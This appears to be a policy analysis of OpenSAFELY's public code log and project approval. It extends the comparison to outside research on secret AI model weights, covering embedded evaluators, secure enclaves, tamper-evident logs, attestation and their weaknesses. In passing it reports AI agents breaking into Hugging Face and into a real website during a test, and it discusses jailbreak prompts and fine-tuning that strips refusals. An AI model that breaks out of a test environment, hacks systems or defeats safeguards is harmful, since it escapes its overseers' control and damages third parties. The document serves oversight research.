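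Some jurors also feared that politicians would never declare the pandemic over, so emergency sharing would become permanent. A log can't stop a minister from widening the purposes the law allows, and OpenSAFELY did later expand beyond COVID-19. The jurors' support for pandemic research in 2021 is weak evidence that they would accept general research in 2026.

Learning more also made some jurors less trusting. One said, "because we know – we have lost trust". Others planned to look into the organisations involved or change the permissions on their own records. Laverty and colleagues warn that an organisation can publish records, claim to have done its duty, and leave the public with information they can't interpret or act on. OpenSAFELY's log carries some of this risk because most patients can't read analysis code.

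Trust is a poor measure of safety. A survey of UK Biobank's volunteers just before the Guardian's report in March 2026 could have found high trust even though their data was already online. Juries can show what people will accept, which matters a great deal to a service that depends on their records, but they can't show whether the safeguards prevent misuse.

### Public involvement after the juries

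OpenSAFELY ran a six-month pilot of public involvement in 2022. *OpenSAFELY NHS Service Restoration Observatory 2* (Curtis, MacKenna and colleagues, 2023) describes a group of about 12 people, known as the Digital Critical Friends, who met every two weeks to review the platform's website, governance process and principles for researchers. A group like this can spot a confusing explanation or a missing safeguard, but it is too small to measure public opinion, and its members were advising the organisation that set it up.

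In late 2024, NHS England was coordinating its own public deliberations with those for the government's 10 Year Plan for health. That November, Cathie Sudlow recommended a national research service in her review of the country's health data, so the public now had to consider permanent arrangements for all kinds of research. People who would tolerate a rushed system in an emergency might reasonably want stricter rules for a permanent one.

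### Why GP bodies and medConfidential accept OpenSAFELY

medConfidential has criticised many NHS data projects, but it wrote favourably about OpenSAFELY in medConfidential's *The first Goldacre Review*, its response to Goldacre and Morley. It called the platform a safe way to get results from "specified, approved queries run on data in situ". That phrase includes two safeguards besides openness: someone has approved the query, and the data stays put. The group strongly supported sharing code as well, but as one part of a system in which patients could opt out and nobody sent copies of their records to researchers.

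It also wanted anyone legally responsible for the data to be able to stop its use, because it thought this power to "pull the plug" keeps everyone else honest, especially organisations that are less than transparent. A public log would give a GP practice better grounds for stopping the use of its data, but the practice would still need the power to do so.

But medConfidential didn't trust NHS England to use its power to approve projects well. It predicted that NHS England would turn down genuine research, sometimes because it "won't like the answers". This is a serious objection to letting one public body decide who may study the health service it runs. Independent advice and published reasons for decisions would help, but a log of the code that was run would not, because it wouldn't include rejected studies.

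The BMA and the RCGP have a formal say in OpenSAFELY's projects. They have less say over some other uses of NHS data, and the BMA has been much more hostile to those uses. Pulse's *BMA to urge GPs to promote data opt-outs* reports that the BMA's policy is to "challenge the growing role" of Palantir in NHS data services. The BMA warned that if it saw evidence of improper use, including use that patients wouldn't reasonably expect, it would support GPs in reminding patients of their right to opt out.

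GP bodies also have their own interests, because anyone who can block a project has a reason to defend that power, whether or not it protects patients. Pulse allows only GPs to comment on its report of one dispute, and one commenter called the objectors "monopolists trying to protect their monopoly".

### The case for easier access

Supporters of easier access argue that slow decisions also harm patients, by delaying research that could help them. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a health data science charity, ran its own approval process for one large NHS data programme. Its decisions took a month on average, and it was trying to make them faster. On OpenSAFELY, the University of Nottingham almost certainly waited more than three months in 2026 just for the GP representatives' advice.

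OpenSAFELY doesn't let researchers browse the records or use most machine learning. These rules can frustrate careful researchers as much as careless ones, and a public log wouldn't remove the privacy reasons for the rules.

The government has sympathised with calls for easier access. According to medConfidential, the Health Secretary said in 2025 that he wanted to take decisions about access to GP data away from the profession. In the same year, there was a dispute over an AI model that nobody had consulted GPs about.

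### Foresight, an AI model trained on 57 million people's records

Foresight is a generative AI model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Its developers hoped it would forecast events such as heart attacks and hospital admissions early enough for doctors to intervene. They trained it on records from about 57 million people in England, with names and other direct identifiers removed. Researchers at University College London and King's College London were testing it, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025).

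The training took place in NHS England's secure data environment, not on OpenSAFELY. It used a national collection of GP records that the NHS had assembled for pandemic planning and research. The researchers had access through an agreement between NHS England and a group of universities, for the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre's programme on COVID-19 and cardiovascular disease. The centre is part of HDR UK.

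HDR UK appears to have approved Foresight itself. The fullest account is medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). medConfidential is a party to the dispute and openly hostile to HDR UK, but the complaint quotes HDR UK's own documents. Under the programme's written procedures, an Approvals & Oversight Board decided on each new project. According to the announcement of Foresight, the centre's "rigorous approval processes" gave the researchers access. NHS England suggested to medConfidential that it hadn't reviewed the project.

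| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2020 and July 2021 | The GP advisory group discussed the overall COVID-19 programme |
| 2023 | Work on Foresight began |
| February 2024 | NHS England's data advisers discussed the programme, but their minutes don't mention Foresight |
| May 2025 | HDR UK announced the model in a press release |
| Early June 2025 | NHS England paused Foresight after the GP bodies objected |
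| 12 June 2025 | The data advisers reviewed other projects that HDR UK had already approved |
| 6 July 2025 | medConfidential published its complaint |
| 26 September 2025 | The ICO partly refused a request for its correspondence about Foresight |

A minister told Parliament that the agreement predated the data advisers' group, according to Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025). That explains why the group didn't review the original agreement, but not why the advisers apparently heard nothing about Foresight when they discussed the programme in February 2024, after work on the model had begun.

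### What had been public, and what GPs had not been told

The public could have found out about Foresight only if they knew where to look. HDR UK had a project page on the Data Science Centre's website, and one of the researchers had a web page about the work. NHS England's register listed the overall programme but not Foresight. medConfidential says the register also omitted more than 100 other projects under the programme, some of which may not have used GP data. By July 2025, medConfidential had found no academic paper on the model.

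The GP bodies were concerned about the use of patient data, not about AI research as such. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA said GPs hadn't known that anyone was using data collected for COVID-19 research to train Foresight, so he was unsure whether the project had followed the correct processes or matched what patients expected. In RCGP (2025), the college's chair wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". The two bodies' joint IT committee wrote to NHS England that it was "very surprised and extremely concerned", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*.

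The committee asked NHS England to pause the processing and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England agreed to pause while its data protection officer carried out a review. It said that patient privacy was central to the project and that strict controls kept the data secure. That was a reasonable answer to fears of a leak, but the GPs were mainly complaining about permission.

The technology secretary called the data "anonymised" in the press release, but the ICO's guidance treats pseudonymised data as personal data. If the records were still personal data, purpose limitation law applied, and training a general health model on them would need a justification under the programme's COVID-19 purpose.

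### How the dispute ended

According to medConfidential, NHS England also stopped HDR UK from approving new projects and sent its pending ones to the data advisers. NHS England's Advisory Group for Data (2025) recorded that the application the advisers received on 12 June named 16 universities, but not HDR UK, as legally responsible for the data. medConfidential reports that the advisers didn't support most of the pending projects, although HDR UK had approved them all. Two groups of reviewers can therefore reach very different decisions about the same research. This doesn't mean that most of the projects were harmful, because the advisers may have wanted better paperwork in some cases.

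The pause on Foresight was supposed to last until NHS England finished its review. It is unclear whether work resumed or whether the ICO decided that anyone had broken the law. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its list of information requests, shows that months after the pause, the regulator was still withholding part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model.

medConfidential accepted that the model was still in a locked folder in NHS England's secure environment. Its complaint was that HDR UK and NHS England had broken their promises about who would decide and what the data was for. The project lost the confidence of GP bodies without any report of a leak.

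### Whether a public log would have exposed Foresight sooner

A log like OpenSAFELY's would probably have let outsiders object earlier. Foresight's runs would have started to appear in 2023 or soon after, under the researchers' names. Under OpenSAFELY's usual 12-month rule, the code might have become public in 2024, and a reader who knew some programming would have recognised that it trained an AI model. HDR UK's press release came in May 2025, so a log could have brought the objections forward by many months.

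Someone would still have had to read the log. The GP bodies evidently missed the project page on the Data Science Centre's website, which was much easier to understand than code. They objected soon after a press release in which two cabinet ministers supported the project. A line about Foresight in NHS England's register, which medConfidential already checks, might have alerted campaigners just as early as a log, with far less effort.

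Asking the GP representatives in 2023 would have been better still, because the argument could have happened before anyone trained the model. On OpenSAFELY they would probably have seen an application, and the researchers would have needed an exception to the machine learning rules. Foresight had approval, but the problem was that the organisation running the programme also approved its projects, apparently without telling the GP bodies. A similar arrangement could fail on any platform.

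Earlier exposure wouldn't have settled the dispute. The two sides could have read the same code and still disagreed about whether permission for COVID-19 research covered training a general model, and about who had the right to decide. Exposure gave the GP bodies a reason to complain, but the project stopped because NHS England had the power to pause it.

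## Running and logging outside code on model weights

NHS England could pause Foresight because it controlled the environment where the model was stored. With a commercial AI model, the company that trained it holds the weights, decides who may examine them and runs the computers. None of the leading developers appears to publish a log of the code that outsiders run on its weights. But most of the components needed for such a log already work in existing systems, and since September 2026 two of those developers have begun to give outsiders more access than before.

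### How outsiders reach frontier models

In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which a developer keeps the model and controls what each user can do with it. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who see only a model's replies miss too much.

By late 2025 OpenAI was giving selected testers more access to its models than the public had. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists early checkpoints (versions of a model saved before its release), models with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, the model's written reasoning. Testers signed confidentiality agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish their work.

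Outsiders had less chance to retrain a model. Before releasing gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI asked outside experts to review the methods and results rather than repeat the experiment, because few organisations beyond the major developers have the necessary infrastructure. Remote execution would help because the developer would provide computers as well as access to the weights.

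In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour and hoped to do the embedded evaluation itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. In September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access".

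On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people received company hardware, office space and internal tools. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table also draws on the assessors' own announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

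| Assessor | What it can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | OpenAI pre-approves the staff it can talk to freely |
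| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run in its first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | No publishing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

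OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

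All of this is project approval, and it is stricter than OpenSAFELY's. The developer chooses the organisation and negotiates the subject, and OpenAI also vets Transluce's individual staff. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work because they feared that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival. A developer with that worry is unlikely to let a stranger run code just because the run will be logged publicly.

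### What the public learns from embedded evaluators

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, while METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, does not. Anthropic can make METR remove information only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

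The first big report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, which was much broader than the terms it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

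METR could also disagree with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can read METR's judgment but can't check most of what it is based on. OpenSAFELY's readers, by contrast, can eventually read the code itself, but without an expert's verdict on it.

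The closest thing to a public log in these pilots is Transluce's promise to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. The report would include refusals, which OpenSAFELY's log can't, but it wouldn't record each experiment. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one reader with some authority will see them unredacted.

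Even people with access can struggle to read the records. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face break-in with six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Readers of a log of every run on a frontier model could easily have the same problem.

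### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public research service, is the closest working parallel to OpenSAFELY's design. A group led from Northeastern University runs it with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers use it through NNsight, the group's free Python library. *NNsight and NDIF*, a 2025 paper by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, describes both.

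Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. She writes a few lines of code that name the model, give it the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and set the output of the tenth layer to zero. If the model then stops answering "Paris", that layer probably matters. Her laptop holds only an outline of the model, with the sizes of its parts but none of the weights. She can catch many mistakes by testing her code on this outline before she sends it, much as OpenSAFELY users test theirs on dummy data.

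NNsight then sends the experiment to NDIF's computers. In the design the paper describes, NNsight sends it as a graph of operations to perform at particular points in the model, so the server doesn't have to run an arbitrary program. NDIF runs the model with her changes and returns the values she marked for saving. Several people can share one copy of a model this way, each with different changes, without altering it for the others.

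NDIF hosts models whose weights are already public. These models have included Meta's Llama 3.1 family. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and few university groups have machines that can run it. Researchers can register for a free key, although NDIF has asked them to apply separately for the largest models. A status page shows which models are available, but NDIF doesn't appear to publish who used which model, or the code and prompts they ran.

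So NDIF is good evidence that people can do detailed work on a model's internals without holding a copy. It doesn't show that such a service can keep weights secret, because Meta already gives Llama's weights away and a user would gain nothing by copying them out of NDIF. NDIF exists to spare researchers the cost of hardware, so it has had little reason to build the output controls that a developer with secret weights would have to add.

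### Pilots with secure enclaves

A secure enclave can keep a model's weights hidden from the tester and the test hidden from the developer. A government institute checking for knowledge of biological weapons, for instance, wouldn't want its questions to leak into the next model's training data. The enclave is an isolated area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. The developer sends encrypted weights, the tester sends encrypted questions, and the enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

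OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this with Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). Beers and Toner describe the pilot in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The pilot used a small public model in place of a secret one. It showed that the steps work together, but not that the method works at the size of a frontier model or would stop someone determined to steal one.

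The same paper covers OpenMined's work for the Christchurch Call, an initiative by governments and technology companies against extremist content online. Outside researchers studied recommendation algorithms at social media companies without receiving the companies' data. They wrote code using mock data and submitted it to the companies, whose staff reviewed each request before the code ran on the real data. This process closely resembles OpenSAFELY's, which also requires approval.

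In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model inside an enclave. It produced a signed statement that a particular model had received a particular score, and a reader can check the signature without trusting either the developer or the auditor. Benchmarks are far easier to handle than open-ended research on a model's internals, because a benchmark is a fixed program with a short output.

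### How to make a log checkable

OpenSAFELY's readers mostly have to trust the team that runs the website. A tamper-evident log requires less trust. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint (32 bytes with the common SHA-256 function). Changing even one comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

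Take a log with four entries. The operator hashes each entry to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It joins the first pair and hashes the result, h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and does the same with the other pair to get h₃₄. Then it hashes those two together:

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The operator publishes the root, which depends on every entry. Anyone who altered entry 3 would change h₃, therefore h₃₄, and therefore the root.

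A reader can check that entry 3 is in the log without downloading the other entries. The operator supplies an inclusion proof, which for a four-entry log consists of two hashes, here h₄ and h₁₂. The reader hashes entry 3, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₃₄ with h₁₂, and compares the result with the published root.

The proof grows slowly, because each extra hash doubles the number of entries it can cover. In a log of 26,291 entries, about the length of OpenSAFELY's, proving that any one entry is there takes at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes, since 15 hashes can cover 2¹⁵ = 32,768 entries. A log of a billion entries would need at most 30 hashes.

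The operator could still cheat by replacing the old tree with a new one. Readers can detect this by keeping old roots and asking for a second kind of proof, also short, that the new tree contains all of the old one in the same order. The operator could also show different trees to different people. Readers can detect that only by comparing roots, so it helps if independent organisations collect and sign them.

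Web browsers already depend on logs like this. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, the companies that vouch for websites' identities record each certificate in public logs. In September 2015 Google found that the logs contained a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. The security company Symantec had issued it, and eventually admitted to issuing well over a hundred improper certificates for other organisations' sites. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate, or Chrome would warn users about sites using Symantec's certificates. This is a rare case of a reader catching misconduct in a public log. Google had a reason to look because its own site could be impersonated, and it could act because it controlled Chrome.

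Hashes also let an operator record something now and reveal it later. If an experiment's prompts are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, the log can contain their hash while an auditor keeps the text, so nobody can later substitute milder prompts unnoticed. The operator should add a random string to short texts before hashing them, because otherwise an outsider could guess likely prompts and check which one matches.

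None of this detects a run that nobody logged, or an entry that was false when someone wrote it.

### Tying the log to the code that ran

Remote attestation deals with part of that problem. In a computer that supports it, a chip hashes the software as it loads at startup and signs the resulting fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Someone elsewhere can check the signature, compare the fingerprint with that of software they have inspected, and decide whether to trust the machine. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips for AI can do this too.

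For a log of research on weights, the steps might run like this:

1. The developer, the researchers and an outside auditor inspect a small program, the runner, and agree on its fingerprint.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and sets up a key service that gives the key only to a machine whose attestation shows the agreed runner.
3. A researcher submits code and inputs. The runner hashes them, writes the entry and waits for proof that the log has included it.
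4. Only then does the runner load the weights and carry out the experiment.
5. The runner hashes the results and signs a receipt that links them to the entry.

If the runner starts only after receiving an inclusion proof, which shows that the code is already in the log, no code can run on that machine without leaving a record. OpenSAFELY's log doesn't guarantee this, because staff can log in without going through the pipeline. But the guarantee covers only machines set up this way. The developer can run any code on its other copies of the weights, so the log would cover all of the outsiders' work but none of the developer's own.

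### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation with a public log at large scale since 2024. Its phones and computers send AI requests that are too demanding for the device to Apple's servers, which Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. These requests can be very personal, so Apple wanted to show that even its own staff couldn't read them.

Apple enters the fingerprint of every version of the server software in a public log that it can add to but not edit. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the server's attestation against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it. Apple also releases the software for researchers to inspect, with a virtual version of the server that they can run on a Mac. It has offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

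In this system, a phone automatically refuses an unlisted server, even if no member of the public reads the log. The refusal provides little assurance, though, unless someone examines the listed software. The same idea could work for model weights, with the key service refusing unlisted servers as the phone does.

But Apple's log for Private Cloud Compute lists programs but doesn't record what people did with them. The servers delete each request after answering it, because keeping a record would defeat their purpose. A research log would have to keep that kind of information, so Private Cloud Compute is a precedent only for proving which software is running.

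### What attestation can't prove

An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it works correctly. If the runner has a bug that lets a researcher's code write to the network, the machine will still produce a valid attestation for it. Outsiders also need to be able to rebuild the program from its source code and get the same fingerprint. Otherwise, they will know only that some unidentified program was loaded.

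The hardware's protections can fail too. In October 2025, academics in the United States published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from machines with current Intel and AMD processors. Someone with those keys can forge attestations. The researchers showed that the attack could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the processor beside them. Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against people who can physically tamper with a machine.

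That exception is a problem for model weights because the developer or its cloud provider can attach a device to the server, while an outside researcher who submits code remotely cannot. Attestation is therefore better at protecting a developer from researchers than at assuring the public that the developer hasn't falsified its log. Independent guards or sealed equipment would reduce this weakness, at some cost.

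Attestation also doesn't cover what surrounds the machine. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, tested OpenAI models in a simulated network and told them that they had no internet access. OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration gave them access anyway. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, which a model then broke into. Anyone reading a log of the code and prompts would have seen an exercise in a closed environment.

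### What an entry for weights must hold

The patient records are already on OpenSAFELY and the researcher supplies only a program, so someone who reads the program can work out what the researcher did. In research on model weights, the researcher also supplies the inputs, which are much of the experiment.

The same code can be harmless or dangerous depending on the data it is given. A ten-line script that loads a model, feeds it a file of prompts and saves the replies could test the model on school history questions. If the file contained requests for help in making a nerve agent and the model had no safeguards, the same script could produce a weapon manual. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, is similar. The standard training script is the same whether the dataset contains medical questions or harmful requests with answers that comply, but training on the harmful dataset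 removes the model's refusals.

| Field | What the entry should hold | What a reader would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person and purpose | Name, employer and stated aim | Any way to detect drift |
| Code | Fingerprint of the exact version and its libraries | What the experiment computed |
| Model version | Fingerprint of the weights, and which safeguards were off | Whether this was the public model or one that never refuses |
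| Prompts | Full text or its fingerprint, with the settings used | What the researcher asked for |
| Fine-tuning data | Fingerprint, number of examples and source | What the training taught the model |
| Surroundings | Network access and any tools the model could use | Whether the model could act outside the test |
| Release | Size, type and fingerprint of each file that left | Whether someone took out part of the weights |

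The model's public name is too vague for the third row, since a developer may hold hundreds of checkpoints of one model. Fine-tuning also creates a new set of weights, which needs its own fingerprint so that later entries can refer to it and readers can trace it back to the data that produced it. When a model acts as an agent, it also reads web pages and the output of its own commands, so a useful record would include the whole transcript, not just the prompts.

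Limiting the size of releases would slow theft because weights are large. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. If a service let each researcher take out 100 megabytes a day, one researcher would need 1,400 days to smuggle out the full model. But the limit would also stop some honest work, because researchers who study a model's internals often want the numbers that each layer produces. This model's 80 layers each produce 8,192 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), or about 1.3 megabytes per token in total. The layer outputs for a text of 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, would take up as much space as the model, so someone who saw only the size of a release couldn't tell which of the two it contained.

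Small releases aren't always safe either. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two older OpenAI models for under $20, by sending ordinary queries to the public service and combining many of the numerical outputs. The log entry should record the kind of numbers released as well as how many, and someone should review all of a researcher's releases together, as OpenSAFELY's output checkers have to do when two tables that are each harmless reveal a patient in combination.

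Much of this information would be hard to publish. Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them, and OpenAI has agreed in some cases not to retain outside testers' data. Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help anyone who copied them from the log. The code itself can also be sensitive, because a script that changes the tenth of 80 layers reveals how many layers the model has, and Anthropic withholds details of architecture even from METR's embedded team. OpenSAFELY avoids this problem by using dummy data, but a researcher can't write code for a model's internals without knowing how the model is built.

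A public log for secret weights would probably be mostly cryptographic fingerprints of files, with names, purposes, dates and sizes in plain text. The public could confirm that nobody had altered the record, but only people the developer trusted with the files themselves could tell what the experiments were.

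## Could a public log replace project approval for model weights?

No leading developer appears to have let outsiders work on secret weights with a public log and no project approval, so the cases for and against doing this both rest on argument rather than experience. Neither applies to models whose weights are already public, because anyone can download those and experiment on them without being logged or approved.

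### The case for relying on a log

Approval takes time, and outside researchers often have little of it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators tend to get days rather than weeks with a model. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A review as slow as OpenSAFELY's in 2026 would have taken far longer than the tests.

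But if a model's release date limits the testing period, dropping project approval wouldn't lengthen it. It would only shorten the negotiations before testing, and a developer could shorten those while keeping approval by adopting standard terms, as Charnock and colleagues suggest.

Delays can also come from the researcher's own institution. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, compared ten programmes that give academics AI models or computing power. Nine stated who could apply, but most left it unclear whether winners needed further permission from their own institution before starting work. Lavinda, a chemist, had won a 25-seat workspace herself and asked her university's IT department whether her students could use it. Eighteen days later she had received only an automated ticket. This is a single, self-reported case, and it concerns ordinary use of a model rather than research on its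 weights. Still, replacing the developer's approval with a log would not have removed the need for her university's permission.

A better argument for a log is that project approval lets a developer refuse projects that might embarrass it. medConfidential suspected that NHS England was tempted to do the same, and the temptation is stronger for a company preparing for a huge stock market listing.

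The publicly known disputes are about publication, not refusal. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. According to the Reuters story in The Indian Express, some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

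According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is among the evaluators who still need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic can block publication of that review.

A developer could keep all these publication clauses even if a public log replaced project approval. The log would make it easier to notice when results go unpublished. If a team ran 300 tests in March and had published nothing by December, a journalist could ask why. But the log wouldn't help a critic who never got an account. The developer owns the computers and can refuse accounts, so abolishing project approval helps critics only if the developer must also admit everyone who meets published conditions.

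Supporters of a log can also argue that it lets outsiders judge what researchers did. *VAMS*, a 2018 paper on auditing access to confidential data, points out that officials sometimes authorise urgent requests orally and complete the paperwork afterwards. A system that blocked unauthorised requests wouldn't work in those cases, so investigators need a record that nobody can alter. This is a good reason to keep a log, but few studies of model weights are so urgent.

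Outsiders' ability to judge the research would depend on what they could read. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that publishing weights lets regulators, campaigners and researchers check a developer's claims for themselves. A log of work on secret weights would let them check much less. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that METR's work was harder to check because of the redactions in its November report, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the redactions also kept readers from interpreting it differently.

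Even a full record may not help much. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of records kept by AI agents, found that examiners who also received a tamper-evident ledger were no better at naming faults than those who did not.

### What a log cannot undo

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs a database of genetic information that approved researchers can download. One dataset included data from a participant who had withdrawn from the study. According to NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations*, the agency asked the 49 users who had downloaded it to destroy their copies, and confirmed that they had done so.

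The recall worked because NIH knew who had the data, and those people had signed agreements and had little reason to keep it. Someone who steals model weights would want to keep them, and could pass copies to people who have signed nothing. Even a perfect log might only identify the thief, without getting the weights back for the developer. Weights can also leak through a study's outputs, so reading the log after the outputs have left may be too late.

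Other harm happens while an experiment is running, as in Irregular's hacking test, which OpenAI disclosed in August. A reader of the log could at best have learned of that harm afterwards.

But that test is also evidence against relying on approval. Irregular had OpenAI's cooperation, and a reviewer can't tell from a plan that a technician will later misconfigure the network. Better containment would have helped more than either a log or another approval.

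### Hazards of publishing code and prompts

Researchers could write code for a secret model by testing it on a small public model first, just as OpenSAFELY's users write their code on dummy data. This would protect the secret model's weights while the code was being written, but it wouldn't make the code safe to publish. In research on dangerous capabilities, the method itself may be dangerous, and it may work on other models too.

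*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some work on testing dangerous capabilities as an area where rivals have a mutual interest, but says methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on what the two countries' AI safety institutes should tell their counterparts abroad, takes a similar view of detailed test methods. Sharing them would help more institutes run tests, but a leak could help malicious people obtain the same dangerous results. That risk comes from sharing between governments, whereas a public log would give the methods to everyone.

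OpenSAFELY usually addresses worries about early publication by letting researchers wait up to a year. For model weights, a delay would solve only some of the problems.

| Material | Hazard if public | Whether a delay helps |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers | Developers can train on them, which spoils the test | Yes, if publication waits until nobody uses the test |
| Prompts that defeat safeguards | Other people can copy them | Only if the developer fixes the weakness, and not for copies already downloaded |
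| Fine-tuning data that removes refusals | Others can use it on models with public weights | Very little |
| Code that reveals a model's design | Competitors can learn from it | Partly, because designs go out of date |

Anthropic gives both danger and commercial value as reasons for keeping some safety information private. These reasons call for different treatment, because information that would help someone build a weapon should stay secret whoever owns the model, but a developer could use commercial value as an excuse to hide almost anything.

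Someone therefore has to decide what to withhold. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee for each decision, made up of at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee would publish that it had withheld something and the basic reason, and others could challenge the decision. The paper warns that without such a procedure, the exception could become "a cover for selective opacity".

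This is sensible, but it brings back much of the work a log was supposed to save. At least three people would have to understand each sensitive experiment well enough to judge whether publishing it was safe. They could do this after the run, so the researcher wouldn't have to wait. But if experts are going to read the plan anyway, they can prevent more harm by reading it before the run.

Restricting the details to a smaller audience would avoid publishing hazardous information. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about modeling how AI could cause harm, records support for sharing general findings widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. The workshop also raised the problem of liability, because organisations that expect legal trouble from disclosure have a reason to suppress information. Researchers could likewise keep information out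 of a log if they feared that every honest mistake would lead to a lawsuit.

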